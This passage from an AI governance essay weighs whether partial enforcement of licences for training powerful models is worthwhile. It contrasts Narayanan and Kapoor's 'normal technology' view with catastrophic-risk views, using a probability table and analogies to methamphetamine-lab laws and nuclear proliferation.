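Narayanan and Kapoor take nearly the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They regard catastrophic loss of control as speculative and expect most harm to come from people using AI for their own ends. They think society can limit that harm at many points after a model is built, such as at laboratories that sell DNA or companies that run vulnerable software. They oppose licences for building powerful models, partly because malicious actors can ignore them. But a regulator who shared their view of the risk and still wanted licences could accept partial compliance, since each additional licensed developer would reduce the harm a little.

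Much of this dispute is about the chance that one finished unlicensed model causes a catastrophe. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe from ten attempts, assuming each finished model carries an independent risk.

| Chance that a finished model causes catastrophe | No enforcement | 80% of attempts stopped | 99% of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 89% | 10% |
| 10% | 65% | 18% | 1% |
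| 1% | 10% | 2% | 0.1% |

Stopping 80% of attempts barely helps in the top row, but in the bottom row it removes about 80% of the risk, much as it would with an ordinary dangerous product. Partial enforcement can therefore be well worth having even against catastrophic harm, if any one model is unlikely to cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to estimate that probability, because they think there are no comparable past events to base it on. Scher and colleagues would put it very high for superintelligence, but an unlicensed run would not necessarily produce superintelligence.

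People who disagree about how much unlicensed training a regime could tolerate will draw opposite lessons from the same precedent. The laws that reduced home methamphetamine laboratories by 36% were a success if each closed laboratory meant one less fire, but not if a single remaining laboratory could destroy the country. The spread of nuclear weapons to only ten countries looks like a success if the danger grows with each new owner, but not if the first owner was enough to end the world.

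Even with better evidence about enforcement, people would disagree about how much unlicensed training a regime could tolerate, because they disagree about how much harm one model could do. If a trial proved that an authority could stop 95% of unlicensed runs, a regulator who saw AI as an ordinary product would expect a 95% reduction in harm, while someone who thought one finished model would be fatal would expect a 40% chance of disaster from ten attempts.
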